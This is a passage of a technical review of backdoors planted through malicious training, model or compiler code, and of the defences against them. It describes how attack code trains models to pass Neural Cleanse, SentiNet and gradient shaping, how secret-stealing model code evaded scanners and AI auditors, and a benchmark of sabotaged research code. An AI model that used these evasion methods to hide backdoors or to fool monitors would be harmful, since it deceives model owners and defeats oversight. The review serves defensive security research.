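The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence about code that nobody has flagged. Malware that steals passwords has to read private files and send them somewhere, and security software can look for both, but poisoned loss code needs to do neither. Li and colleagues tested their own malicious model code with four security scanners, which raised no alerts. They also had two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, do 30 routine code reviews together, none of which identified the attack. In one review that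 the researchers call typical, the AI rated the gradient-altering code as high risk but mistook it for a misguided attempt to keep training stable.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose there have been $n$ attacks, and each independently had a probability $q$ of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If there had been five attacks, each with a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance of all five going undiscovered would be about 3%, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against there having been that many. With a 1% chance of discovery, it would be about 95%, and the lack of known cases would be almost no evidence against five attacks. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery, $q$, for code-poisoning backdoors.

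The attackers' behaviour suggests another reason why known cases are lacking. According to Martin, within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Stolen credentials can also help an attacker hijack more packages, as PyPI points out. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the victim trains a suitable model and uses it, and the attacker can then find the model and benefit from the trigger, so most thieves would probably prefer the credentials. This reasoning applies less to an attacker who wants to control a particular organisation's model, who would also have more reason to avoid an attack as conspicuous as the ones on LiteLLM.

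## Why defences against poisoned data often miss poisoned code

Each backdoor defence assumes that a backdoor leaves certain signs, such as odd examples in the dataset or a small trigger that works on every input. Malicious code makes some of these assumptions false. Others hold for the basic Blind Attack, but the attacker can add code that trains the model to violate them.

### Filters with nothing to find

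The simplest defence is to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Methods such as activation clustering and spectral signatures run the training examples through a model and look for a group whose internal values differ from those of the rest of their class. This can work only if some of the stored examples contain the trigger, as they do in *BadNets*. In the Blind Attack none of them do, so even a perfect filter would find nothing to delete.

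Some filters work during training. One that Wu and colleagues describe, anti-backdoor learning, relies on models usually fitting poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It sets aside examples with suspicious loss values early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. Even against poisoned data, its success depends on how much of the dataset is poisoned. In one test on CIFAR-10, all 500 examples it set aside were poisoned when the attacker had altered 10% of the dataset, but none were when the attacker had altered 5%.

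If the stored data are clean, every example this method sets aside is clean too, and unlearning those examples can only harm the main task. The timing is also wrong, because the Blind Attack may not start until training is nearly finished. The attacker's code also computes the loss values, so they may be unreliable.

Other detectors learn the difference between normal and triggered inputs from examples of both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a defender facing code poisoning has no triggered examples to learn from.

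### Reconstructing a small trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, examines the finished model instead of the data. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give one particular label to any picture. The search adjusts a pattern $p$ and a mask $w$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1-w) \odot x + w \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print the formula with $w$ and $1-w$ swapped, which would make the smallest mask replace the whole picture.) For a suspected label $y^*$, the search minimises

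$$\|w\|_1 + L(\theta(x'), y^*)$$

The first term adds up the mask values, so it measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. The second term is low when the model gives the altered picture the label $y^*$. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's label has to repeat the search for each possible label.

The Blind Attack's ImageNet pattern covers 9 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224 × 224 picture, so an exact mask of it would have a size of 9. The search can also find a pattern for a model with no backdoor, because a large enough patch can force almost any label. The defender therefore has to assume that backdoor triggers are smaller than the patches that fool clean models.

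This assumption does not depend on how the backdoor got into the model. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran Neural Cleanse on an ImageNet model they had backdoored with malicious loss code, it clearly identified the small trigger. An owner who ran the test would have caught the basic attack.

Neural Cleanse is less suitable for backdoors that don't give every input the same label. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested it on a *BadNets* model whose backdoor gave different classes different wrong labels. The defence left the attack success rate unchanged at 94.41%. The backdoor that adds two digits should cause Neural Cleanse the same difficulty, and the "Ed Wood" backdoor has no pixels for it to reconstruct.

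Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also say that such methods can't detect physical triggers. This may not be true of the toy figure they used as a trigger, because the model learned it from drawn rectangles, and a search for patches might well find similar rectangles.

The method also needs a threshold for what counts as "small". *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) reports that its backdoored CIFAR-10 model had a higher anomaly score than a clean model, but not high enough to be flagged.

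### Looking for unusual focus

SentiNet, another defence for image models, assumes that a backdoored model pays attention to the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the picture. It uses a technique called Grad-CAM to work out which regions mattered for the model's answer. The last pooling layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the picture some feature appears. Grad-CAM computes the average effect of each map on the score $c^y$ for label $y$, and uses these averages to combine the maps:

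$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial c^y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad h = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k a_k A^k\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose two maps have average effects of 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 3 and 1, the sum is $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$, so the region supports the label. Where the values are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into 0.

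SentiNet then cuts out the important region and pastes it into other pictures. If the model gives all of them the same label, the region is probably a trigger. The test needs a picture that contains the trigger, so it is useful mainly when the model is in service and someone tries to use the backdoor.

The assumption again held for the basic Blind Attack. The heat map for a triggered image showed that the model focused on the trigger's location.

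### Training a model to pass the test

Neural Cleanse and SentiNet both measure something about a model, such as the size of a mask or the location of the model's focus. If an attacker can express that measurement as a loss, malicious loss code can train the model so that the measurement looks normal. The optional third term in the Blind Attack's combined loss serves this purpose, and MGDA can balance it against the main-task and backdoor terms.

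Someone who only poisons data has much less control over this, because they can influence the model only through the examples they add. A dishonest contractor who runs the training could do the same as the malicious code.

To evade Neural Cleanse, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the model to resist the kind of patch the method looks for. To evade SentiNet, they penalised differences between the model's focus on triggered pictures and on ordinary ones. They also tested the attack against gradient shaping, a defence described below. All three tests used the 9-pixel "hen" backdoor and fine-tuned a ResNet18 on ImageNet:

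| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Drop caused by the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 68.20% | 0.9 points | 99.94% |
| SentiNet | 68.76% | 0.3 points | 99.97% |
| Gradient shaping | 66.01% | None | 99.15% |

The first two drops are relative to a normal model's accuracy of 69.1%. Without any evasion, this backdoor had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the drops come from the evasion.

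After the evasion training, Neural Cleanse found a larger mask than the one it found for a clean model. The real trigger still worked, and a mask of 9 pixels was still a good solution to the minimisation problem above, but the search did not find it. A search that started from different patterns or used another method might still succeed, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report no such test.

### Limiting the influence of rare examples

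Gradient shaping tries to stop a model from learning a backdoor in the first place. It assumes that triggered examples are rare and pull the weights in an unusual direction. The defence borrows its method from DP-SGD, a form of training designed to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. The program computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens it if it is longer than a limit $S$, and adds random noise:

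$$g^{DP} = \text{Clip}(\nabla \ell, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Suppose one picture in a batch of 100 is poisoned, and its gradient has a length of 40 in the direction of the backdoor. It adds 0.4 to the batch's average gradient in that direction. Limiting each picture's gradient to a length of 10 reduces that contribution to 0.1, and the added noise can hide much of what is left.

The Blind Attack adds a backdoor loss to the loss on every batch. Malicious code might give each of the 100 gradients a component of 2 towards the backdoor. If no gradient is longer than the clipping limit of 10, clipping changes nothing, and the average still has a component of 2, which is 20 times what the poisoned picture contributed after clipping. The backdoor isn't an outlier here because every gradient has the same component towards it.

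Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a limit of 10 and noise of 0.05, which countered an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data, but the Blind Attack still succeeded 99.15% of the time. They acknowledge that the version that alters only a tenth of the batches would be more vulnerable, because its backdoor gradients are less common.

The table's accuracy drop of zero compares two models that were both trained with gradient shaping. The defence itself had lowered accuracy from 69.1% to about 66%, so an owner who adopted it would lose about three points and still have the backdoor. Gradient shaping also makes training much slower and uses more memory, which would make the attack's extra computation harder to notice.

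### Why DP-SGD stopped the theft attack

DP-SGD had the opposite result in the experiments by Li and colleagues on malicious model code that steals secrets from fine-tuning data. It reduced recovery of the secrets from nearly 100% to zero. They used a privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 4$. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much any one training example can affect the outcome. For any outcome $O$, and for two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example,

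$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta$$

where $A$ is the training program and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $e^4$ is about 55.

The results differ mainly because the "hen" backdoor is a single rule that the malicious code teaches with every picture, while a stolen phone number may appear in only one example. Leaving out any one picture would make no difference to the backdoor, so the privacy guarantee does not restrict it. A model that had never seen a particular ten-digit number would produce it with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. Under the guarantee, having the number in one training example could raise this to at most about 1 in 180 million, plus $\delta$.

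The guarantee does not strictly apply to the theft attack, though. It requires each example to affect training only through its own shortened gradient, but the malicious code keeps a list of secrets and trains on them again in later steps. The zero is therefore an experimental result that the guarantee does not cover.

The settings also differed greatly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report no value of $\varepsilon$, but noise of 0.05 with a limit of 10 is very weak by the standards of privacy research, where the noise is usually comparable in size to the limit. Stronger noise might have weakened the "hen" backdoor too, but it would probably have made the model much less accurate.

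The two attacks also tolerate different amounts of noise. A stolen secret must be exact, so the attack fails if the model reproduces only 15 of 16 digits. A backdoor works as long as the classifier scores "hen" even slightly higher than the other labels, so it can survive noise that ruins an exact copy.

On tasks where the model had to gain a new ability, the protection from DP-SGD removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning normally raised a score from 0.40 to 0.60, for example, the protected model would score less than 0.50. A company might decide that such a model wasn't worth training.

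Li and colleagues also argue that the malicious model code could switch DP-SGD off during training. They don't report an experiment on this, but it is plausible because DP-SGD tools often attach extra functions to the model, and the attacker's code runs in the same program. The Blind Attack's code couldn't do this under that paper's assumptions, which limit it to computing the loss.

### Searching for triggers in text

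ONION, a defence for language models, looks for words that don't belong. It removes each word of an input in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how predictable the remaining text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high for surprising text. If the whole input has perplexity $P$ and the input without word $i$ has perplexity $P_i$, the word's suspicion score is

$$P - P_i$$

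A random string in an ordinary sentence gets a high score because the sentence becomes much more natural without it. ONION deletes high-scoring words before the input reaches the model.

ONION relies on the trigger being made of odd words surrounded by normal ones. Li and colleagues wrote the queries for their theft attack in a form that ONION's word-by-word comparison could not handle, and 99.89% of the thefts still succeeded. Someone who poisons data can also choose a trigger with ONION in mind, so this weakness isn't specific to code poisoning. The "Ed Wood" backdoor would probably get past ONION too, because the name fits its sentence in a naturally written review.

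Li and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does for images. They assumed the defender already knew a fixed word in the stolen answers, which made the task easier. They then adjusted the input over 500 steps to try to make the model produce that word, but they found no valid query and recovered none of the secrets.

Neural Cleanse can improve a pattern gradually because a patch that nearly matches the trigger often has some effect. In the theft attack, however, the identifier in each query comes from a cryptographic hash. Similar identifiers are unrelated, so an almost correct guess does not help the search get closer. A single search of 500 steps is a modest test, but more steps would not solve this problem.

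A defender who knew the rest of the query could guess identifiers. The identifiers in Li and colleagues' examples have six hexadecimal characters, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. If the model had stored 850 secrets, roughly one guess in 20,000 would match. But a defender would normally learn the form of the query by reading the malicious code, and would by then have found the attack.

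Checking the model's answers did not work reliably either. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens text for harmful content, blocked 77% of the answers when the secrets were in plain text, but only 6% when the attack disguised the secrets before the model learned them. The filter relies on the meaning of the text, and a disguised password resembles a meaningless reference number.

### A proof that small changes can't matter

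An attacker can train a model to pass a test that only looks for signs of a backdoor, but a mathematical proof leaves less room for this. A model is certifiably robust at an input $x$ if

$$\theta(x') = \theta(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r$$

In other words, no change up to size $r$ alters the label. If adding the trigger is a change within that limit, it can't alter the label either. This holds whether the backdoor came from data or from code. To pass, an attacker would have to train a model in which the trigger doesn't change the label of that input, so the backdoor wouldn't work on it.

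The defence assumes that the trigger is a small change, but whether it is depends on how the defender measures size. Suppose each of a pixel's three colour values runs from 0 to 1, and the trigger turns one black pixel white. The ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures is then $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. A proof that covers distances up to 0.5 doesn't cover this trigger, but a proof that covers any change to a single pixel would rule it out.

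Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that certified robustness works against backdoors triggered by small changes to the input, but point out that it doesn't help against semantic or physical triggers. A review that mentions Ed Wood, for example, is an ordinary input rather than a slightly altered version of another one. Certification can also make a model less accurate, because some small changes should alter the label. A short line at the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7.

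Failing to get a certificate is weak evidence of a backdoor, since ordinary models are often sensitive to small changes too. A certificate covers only the analysed function. ImpNet adds its backdoor during compilation, so it could leave a certified model's file unchanged and still produce a backdoored program.

### Pruning and fine-tuning after training

The remaining family of defences tries to remove a backdoor from a trained model, often without first checking whether there is one. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then trains the reduced network further on clean data. It assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that the main task rarely uses. Adversarial neuron pruning instead removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then uses the copy to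 guide the repair of the original.

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* compares these methods on the *BadNets* model mentioned earlier, which nobody had trained with poisoned code. The last column uses a score from Wu and colleagues, calculated here from the other figures. It is

$$\frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

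where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.63% | 94.41% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 85.54% | 3.68% | 0.91 |
| Fine-pruning | 88.20% | 66.13% | 0.61 |
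| Neural attention distillation | 89.63% | 1.01% | 0.94 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.01% | 0.69% | 0.96 |
| Neural Cleanse | 94.63% | 94.41% | 0.50 |

Three of the methods almost eliminated the backdoor, although plain fine-tuning cost nine points of accuracy. Fine-pruning left two thirds of triggered pictures misclassified.

All of these methods work on the finished weights, so in principle they suit a model with a code-based backdoor just as well. Most need clean examples, and a victim of code poisoning has a whole dataset of them, while someone with poisoned data may have none. The owner must do the repair with uninfected software, though, or the malicious loss code will train the backdoor back in.

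Fine-tuning may fail to remove a backdoor even when the defender has good clean data. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, it sometimes removed a backdoor more easily when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. With 5% poisoned, the model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning examples correctly, so it had little left to learn and its weights barely moved. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it more. A model from the Blind Attack has trained on all of the owner's clean data and is about as accurate as a normal one. Fine-tuning may therefore barely change it for the same reason, but nobody appears to have tested that explanation on it.

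Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test fine-pruning either. They say only that an attacker could evade it by training the model to have similar internal values on triggered and ordinary inputs. That is a reasonable prediction, since it would undermine the assumption that the backdoor uses separate neurons. The same training is less certain to defeat adversarial neuron pruning, which came out after the Blind Attack and selects neurons by their sensitivity instead of their activity.

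Repairing the weights would not remove an architectural backdoor, which does not depend on them.

### How far the claim of evading "any known defense" holds

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that their attack can "evade any known defense". They name 18 defences, sort them into three families and test one from each. Seven search for input changes that activate a backdoor, nine look for unusual behaviour inside the model, and two suppress outliers. The tests show that Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and gradient shaping can fail against malicious loss code. For the other 15, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov rely on the argument that methods in the same family have the same weakness.

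That argument is fairly strong for defences that use the same kind of evidence. It is weaker for the family of nine, which includes methods as different as filtering training examples and pruning neurons. Certified robustness is also an exception to the claim, since by the paper's own account a certificate can rule out small pixel triggers.

Later benchmarks have not settled the matter. Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, using four networks and four image datasets, but they give no separate results for the Blind Attack. On the network they discuss, with 5% of the data poisoned, most defences reduced attack success without a large loss of accuracy. Two older methods that look for poisoned examples, activation clustering and spectral signatures, did badly on all four datasets. Adversarial neuron pruning worked well on three datasets but much less well on the one with the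 most classes.

The claim also omits that malicious code can train a model to pass a particular test only if the attacker included that test before releasing the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew which defence each model would face, and they report separate experiments for the three defences, not a single model that evades them all. Each additional test would need another loss term, which would take more computation and might further reduce accuracy. A real attacker wouldn't know which test the owner was going to run, and the owner could use one that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the code.

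Owners can't rely on that advantage, because many would choose a well-known published method, and an attacker could prepare for the most popular ones. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that no single defence stops all backdoors, and that attackers who know a defence can sometimes get around it. The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper makes: passing one of these three tests is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor if its training code came from an untrusted source.

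## Defences that check code, computation and provenance

Malicious loss code can train a model to pass a test for backdoors. The model's owner can still look for the attack by reading the code and measuring the extra computation during training.

### Comparing each training step with a signed graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed the trusted computational graph as a defence in the same paper as the Blind Attack. The attack has to run the model a second time to compute the backdoor loss, which adds operations to the computational graph.

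In a tiny model with a convolution, an activation and a final layer, a normal training step has four operations, including the loss computation. An attacked step performs those four operations twice, multiplies each loss by its weight and adds the results, which makes 4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 11 operations. This count doesn't depend on the trigger or the attacker's label, so the defender doesn't need to know them.

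The defence has three steps:

1. An expert builds the correct graph and checks it.
2. The expert saves the graph, signs it and publishes it with the model's code.
3. On every training step, the owner's program compares the graph behind the loss value with the signed one. The two should match exactly.

Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, because malicious code can compute a loss without calling the library's function. The comparison has to cover every step because the attack can succeed even if it affects only some of them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also mention running the comparison as part of a project's unit tests. That would be a much weaker check, because the attack can wait until training is well under way, so a quick test on an untrained model would find only normal graphs.

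Their prototype shows that the graphs of a normal and an attacked ResNet18 differ. They don't report a false alarm rate or a figure for the slowdown. Requiring an exact match could cause problems for a model that legitimately has several graphs, such as one that skips layers on easy inputs.

Code that changed the model without changing the graph would evade the defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate on its main task. However, the graph lists operations but not data, so a match doesn't show that the model trained on the right pictures and labels. The owner has to check the batch separately.

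### Where the two assumptions fail

The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and that the reference graph is trustworthy. Both assumptions are reasonable for a malicious change to one function in an otherwise sound project, but they fit the other kinds of code poisoning less well.

Malicious augmentation code changes the pictures before they reach the model. The model then performs its usual operations on them, and the graph matches.

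A malicious model definition can corrupt the reference graph. If the expert produces the graph by running a downloaded definition that contains a trigger detector, the detector becomes part of the signed graph, and every training step matches that graph. To avoid this, the expert has to notice the detector before signing or build the reference from an independent description of the architecture. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep such a description for later comparisons.

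The secret-stealing attack by Li and colleagues also starts in model code, so it violates the first assumption. They say the attack might be visible in the structure of the graph or the size of each layer's updates, but they didn't test either. The attacker's code runs in the same program as the graph check, so if it can switch off DP-SGD, as they argue, it might also be able to interfere with this check.

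A malicious compiler that acts after training does not alter any training step. The signed graph describes the model the owner trained, not the compiled program that users run.

### Testing the value of the loss

A value test is simpler than a graph check. The developer prepares a small batch and a fixed model, works out the correct loss by hand, and checks that the code returns it.

Suppose the batch has two pictures, and the model gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The losses are 0.105 and 2.303, so the average should be 1.204. The test might accept anything within 0.001 of that, to allow for small differences between machines. If malicious code mixes in a backdoor loss of 4.605, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it returns

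$$0.4 \times 1.204 + 0.6 \times 4.605 \approx 3.245$$

and the test fails.

A passing test shows only that the code returned the right value on that batch at that moment. If the attack starts only when the loss falls below 2, a test with an untrained ten-class model will miss it, because that model's loss is about 2.303. Recomputing the loss with separate code throughout training, as Amazon's system does, can catch an attack that starts later.

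The loss can also be right when the gradient is wrong, as in the theft attack, so a value test can pass while that attack is running. An owner could check the gradient by changing a weight $w$ slightly in both directions and measuring how the loss responds:

$$\frac{\ell(w+h) - \ell(w-h)}{2h}$$

If the loss is $w^2$ and $w$ is 3, changing $w$ by $h = 0.1$ in each direction gives $(9.61 - 8.41)/0.2 = 6$, the correct derivative. If the training program used a gradient of 8, something other than the visible loss would be contributing the extra 2. For a large model, the owner could test a random sample of weights. Li and colleagues don't report trying this. The Blind Attack might pass this test because its gradient matches the number it returns, so an owner would need both tests.

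### What human reviewers notice

Briglia and colleagues asked 14 people to find an architectural backdoor. Ten were doctoral students, three worked in industry and one was a master's student. They had more time than the students in the experiment by Langford and colleagues, but the result was worse.

Each participant received a clean and a backdoored definition of each of two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The malicious lines made up 1% to 1.5% of a file. For the first 15 minutes, the participants had no warning and chose the version they preferred. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features, and nobody raised a security concern.

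The researchers then told the participants that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several participants marked ordinary parts of the models as suspicious.

Five minutes is short for a security review, and 14 people are too few to establish a detection rate, as Briglia and colleagues acknowledge. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because participants had only the relevant files to search rather than a whole library. The first phase is more informative, since most code reviews happen without any warning. Reviewers judging quality sometimes mistook the backdoor for a useful feature.

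Briglia and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the model's computation during use. It measures how similar the model's internal representations are from one layer to the next, and flags inputs whose pattern differs from that of clean examples. On BLIP, it caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones.

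Even with the better false alarm rate, the Qwen3-VL monitor would raise about 260 false alarms for every real one if one request in 10,000 contained the trigger. The researchers' method does help with the investigation, though, because it correctly identified the word that had set off the backdoor in 499 of the 500 cases.

### Scanners and AI auditors

The four scanners, Bandit, Semgrep, ModelScan and YARA, raised no alert on the theft attack. Li and colleagues used them to look for common security mistakes, unsafe machine-learning code, dangerous content in weight files and known backdoor patterns. None of these tasks includes checking whether a gradient is correct, so the result shows a gap in the scanners' coverage more than a failure at their usual job.

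The 30 AI audits were broader but also missed the attack. Gemini 3 Pro did 20 and GPT-5.6 Sol did 10, each with access to the whole project. Both models were prompted to do a routine safety review covering vulnerabilities, risks to data integrity and departures from good practice. The prompt didn't mention backdoors, because an unsuspecting user would have no reason to ask about them.

The audit that flagged the gradient code as high risk came close to detecting the attack. It praised the project's security, partly because the code checked that the weight file was unaltered, but recommended adding a setting to turn the gradient code on or off. A company that prohibits unexplained changes to gradients could have rejected the model because of that warning, even without recognising an attack. Li and colleagues call for restrictions on custom gradient operations.

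Thirty failures don't prove that detection is impossible. If each audit independently had a 9.5% chance of success, the probability of 30 failures would be

$$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$$

so the experiment is hard to reconcile only with detection rates above about 10%. All the audits also examined the same project with the same prompt. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers didn't test a prompt that asked directly about backdoors. They say that a person who traced the flow of data through the model code might find the attack.

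Auditors did better when they knew what to suspect. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes a test built from nine machine-learning research projects, each with an honest version and one or two versions altered to change the main finding. The auditors knew that half of the projects they received would be sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and listed up to five possible fixes.

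| Auditor | Ranking score (AUROC) | First fix correct | One of five fixes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The ranking score is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. The human auditors had 15 minutes to read the research paper and 1 hour 45 minutes to examine the code, and they also received an audit by GPT-5.2.

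The auditors' success depended heavily on the type of sabotage. When the sabotage was a plain error in code or mathematics, Gemini's five suggestions almost always included the right one. Poor experimental choices, such as using too little training data, were much harder to find. For four of these, every auditor's success rate was below 20%. Most auditors were also too suspicious, because honest research code contains oddities too.

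None of this sabotage was a backdoor, so the rates don't transfer directly to backdoors. An extra term in a standard loss function resembles a plain error because it can be checked against an accepted formula, while a trigger detector that looks like an unusual layer is closer to a design choice. This suggests that AI auditors may be more useful for checking loss code than new model architectures, but this needs testing.

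### Review and the growth of AI-written code

Code review also depends on reviewers having enough time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes) were labelled as AI-written. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

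| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This offers little reassurance about backdoors, because developers reverse a change when they notice that something has broken, and a backdoored model still does its main task.

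Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in AI research and development projects on GitHub. People reviewed the AI-written ones less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code.

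AI reviewers could fill the gap, but a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) does not support the idea that they remove the problem of having too much code to check. Interviews suggest instead that this problem may lead teams to adopt AI review. These studies cover ordinary development, not attacks, but they make it less safe to assume that a person has carefully read every change to a training library.

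### What pins, signatures and rebuilds certify

An owner who can't read all the code can at least limit whose code runs. According to Li and colleagues, the most direct measure against the theft attack is to refuse remote model code by default and use only models that an established library supports. The owner then relies on the library's maintainers instead of the model's publisher, and can't use many new models.

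Isolating the training machine is a weaker measure. It can stop malicious code from sending files to an attacker, but it can't stop the theft attack, because the code is still allowed to perform the training computations.

Other measures establish where software came from:

| Measure | What it shows when it succeeds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning with a file fingerprint | The file is the same one the owner chose earlier | The chosen file may have been malicious from the start |
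| Signature | Someone with the signing key released the file | The signer may be dishonest, or the key or build system may be in an attacker's hands |
| Reproducible build | The published program matches its public source code | The source, or the tools that everyone builds with, may be malicious |
| Independent recomputation | Two separately written programs agree on the steps checked | Both may rely on the same poisoned component, or the unchecked steps may differ |

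Pinning means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the latest. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different one. Together they protect an existing installation from a hijacked release, though they delay security fixes.

Clifford and colleagues point out that a user who relies on a signature must trust the signer's entire supply chain. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, for example, carried a genuine signature. A reproducible build would probably have exposed it, because anyone who rebuilt that version from LiteLLM's real source code should have got a different file.

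Rebuilding gives less protection against the attack in Ken Thompson's lecture, where the compiler itself adds the malicious code. If the publisher and the checker both use the infected compiler, their files match and both contain the backdoor, so the checker needs a compiler with a different origin.

These practices don't seem to be routine for models yet. In 2025, Childress and colleagues listed cryptographic attestation, meaning signed evidence of how a model was made, as a direction for future work. In 2026, Li and colleagues were still asking developers to make repository signing and audits of model code a standard part of using open models.

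### Recomputing part of the training

If a model's owner suspects that the training software is malicious, they could train a second model with independently written code. If that code is clean, the owner can use the second model instead. Comparing the two models is less useful for detecting a backdoor, because clean training runs with different random choices also produce different weights, and both models may do equally well on ordinary tests.

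Checking individual steps avoids this problem. The owner records the weights before and after a step, along with the batch and any random choices, and later recomputes the step with separate code. In the toy model from the explanation of MGDA, the main task's gradient was $(2, 0)$ and the attack's combined gradient was $(0.2, 0.6)$. With a step size of 0.1, honest training changes the weights by $(-0.2, 0)$ and the attack changes them by $(-0.02, -0.06)$, a difference too large to be a rounding error.

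The owner doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If the attack affects a share $f$ of the steps and the owner checks $n$ steps at random, the chance of missing it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

For the version of the Blind Attack that alters 10% of batches, checking 44 training steps would reduce the chance of missing the attack to about 1%. The owner should choose the steps after training, so that the malicious code can't run correctly on only those steps, and should use software the attacker doesn't control to keep the records. The check covers augmentation only if it starts from the stored examples. It wouldn't detect a data-ordering attack unless the owner also checked how the program chose the batches, because each update would be correct for its batch.

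Proof-of-Learning is a related way to verify training, in which whoever trains a model proves that they did the necessary computation. Clifford and colleagues note that it is meant to deal with stolen models and with training shared between several parties. It wouldn't help against ImpNet, because proof that the training was genuine doesn't show what the compiler does afterwards.

### Looking for a backdoor where it enters

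Clifford and colleagues argue that a defender can reliably detect some backdoors, including the one in their ImpNet attack, only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They mapped the stages of building a model, marking where an attacker could insert a backdoor and where a defender could look for one. ImpNet's backdoor is added during compilation. Checks on the data, architecture and training come too early to find it, and after compilation the evidence is hard to find in the machine code.

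The researchers compiled an infected copy of the language model BERT and examined it with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code, to see how visible the backdoor was. The top-level structure was the same as in a clean program, but one function contained three extra calls and about 600 extra lines among 12,000. The whole program had tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions hinted at their purpose, but someone distributing a compiled model could remove the names. Ghidra already had to invent generic names for 114 functions. They conclude that detection is possible for someone who knows the precise attack, but intractable in general.

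Six hundred lines are 5% of that function, so comparing the program with a clean compilation of the same model should reveal them. A customer could use this comparison to check a supplier's compiled model. It is less useful to defenders who doubt their own compiler, because they would need a second, trustworthy compiler for the comparison and might as well use that one for everything.

A mathematical proof would be stronger than inspection, but it would have to show both that the compiler's optimisations are correct and that they produced the program in question. Clifford and colleagues warn that even such a proof may not be enough, because a correct optimisation can still break a security guarantee in the source code.

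They also considered running the compiled model twice, once on the original input and once with slight random noise added. Completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. The image trigger depends on 300 exact values. If noise left each value unchanged with a probability of 90%, the whole trigger would survive with a probability of

$$0.9^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

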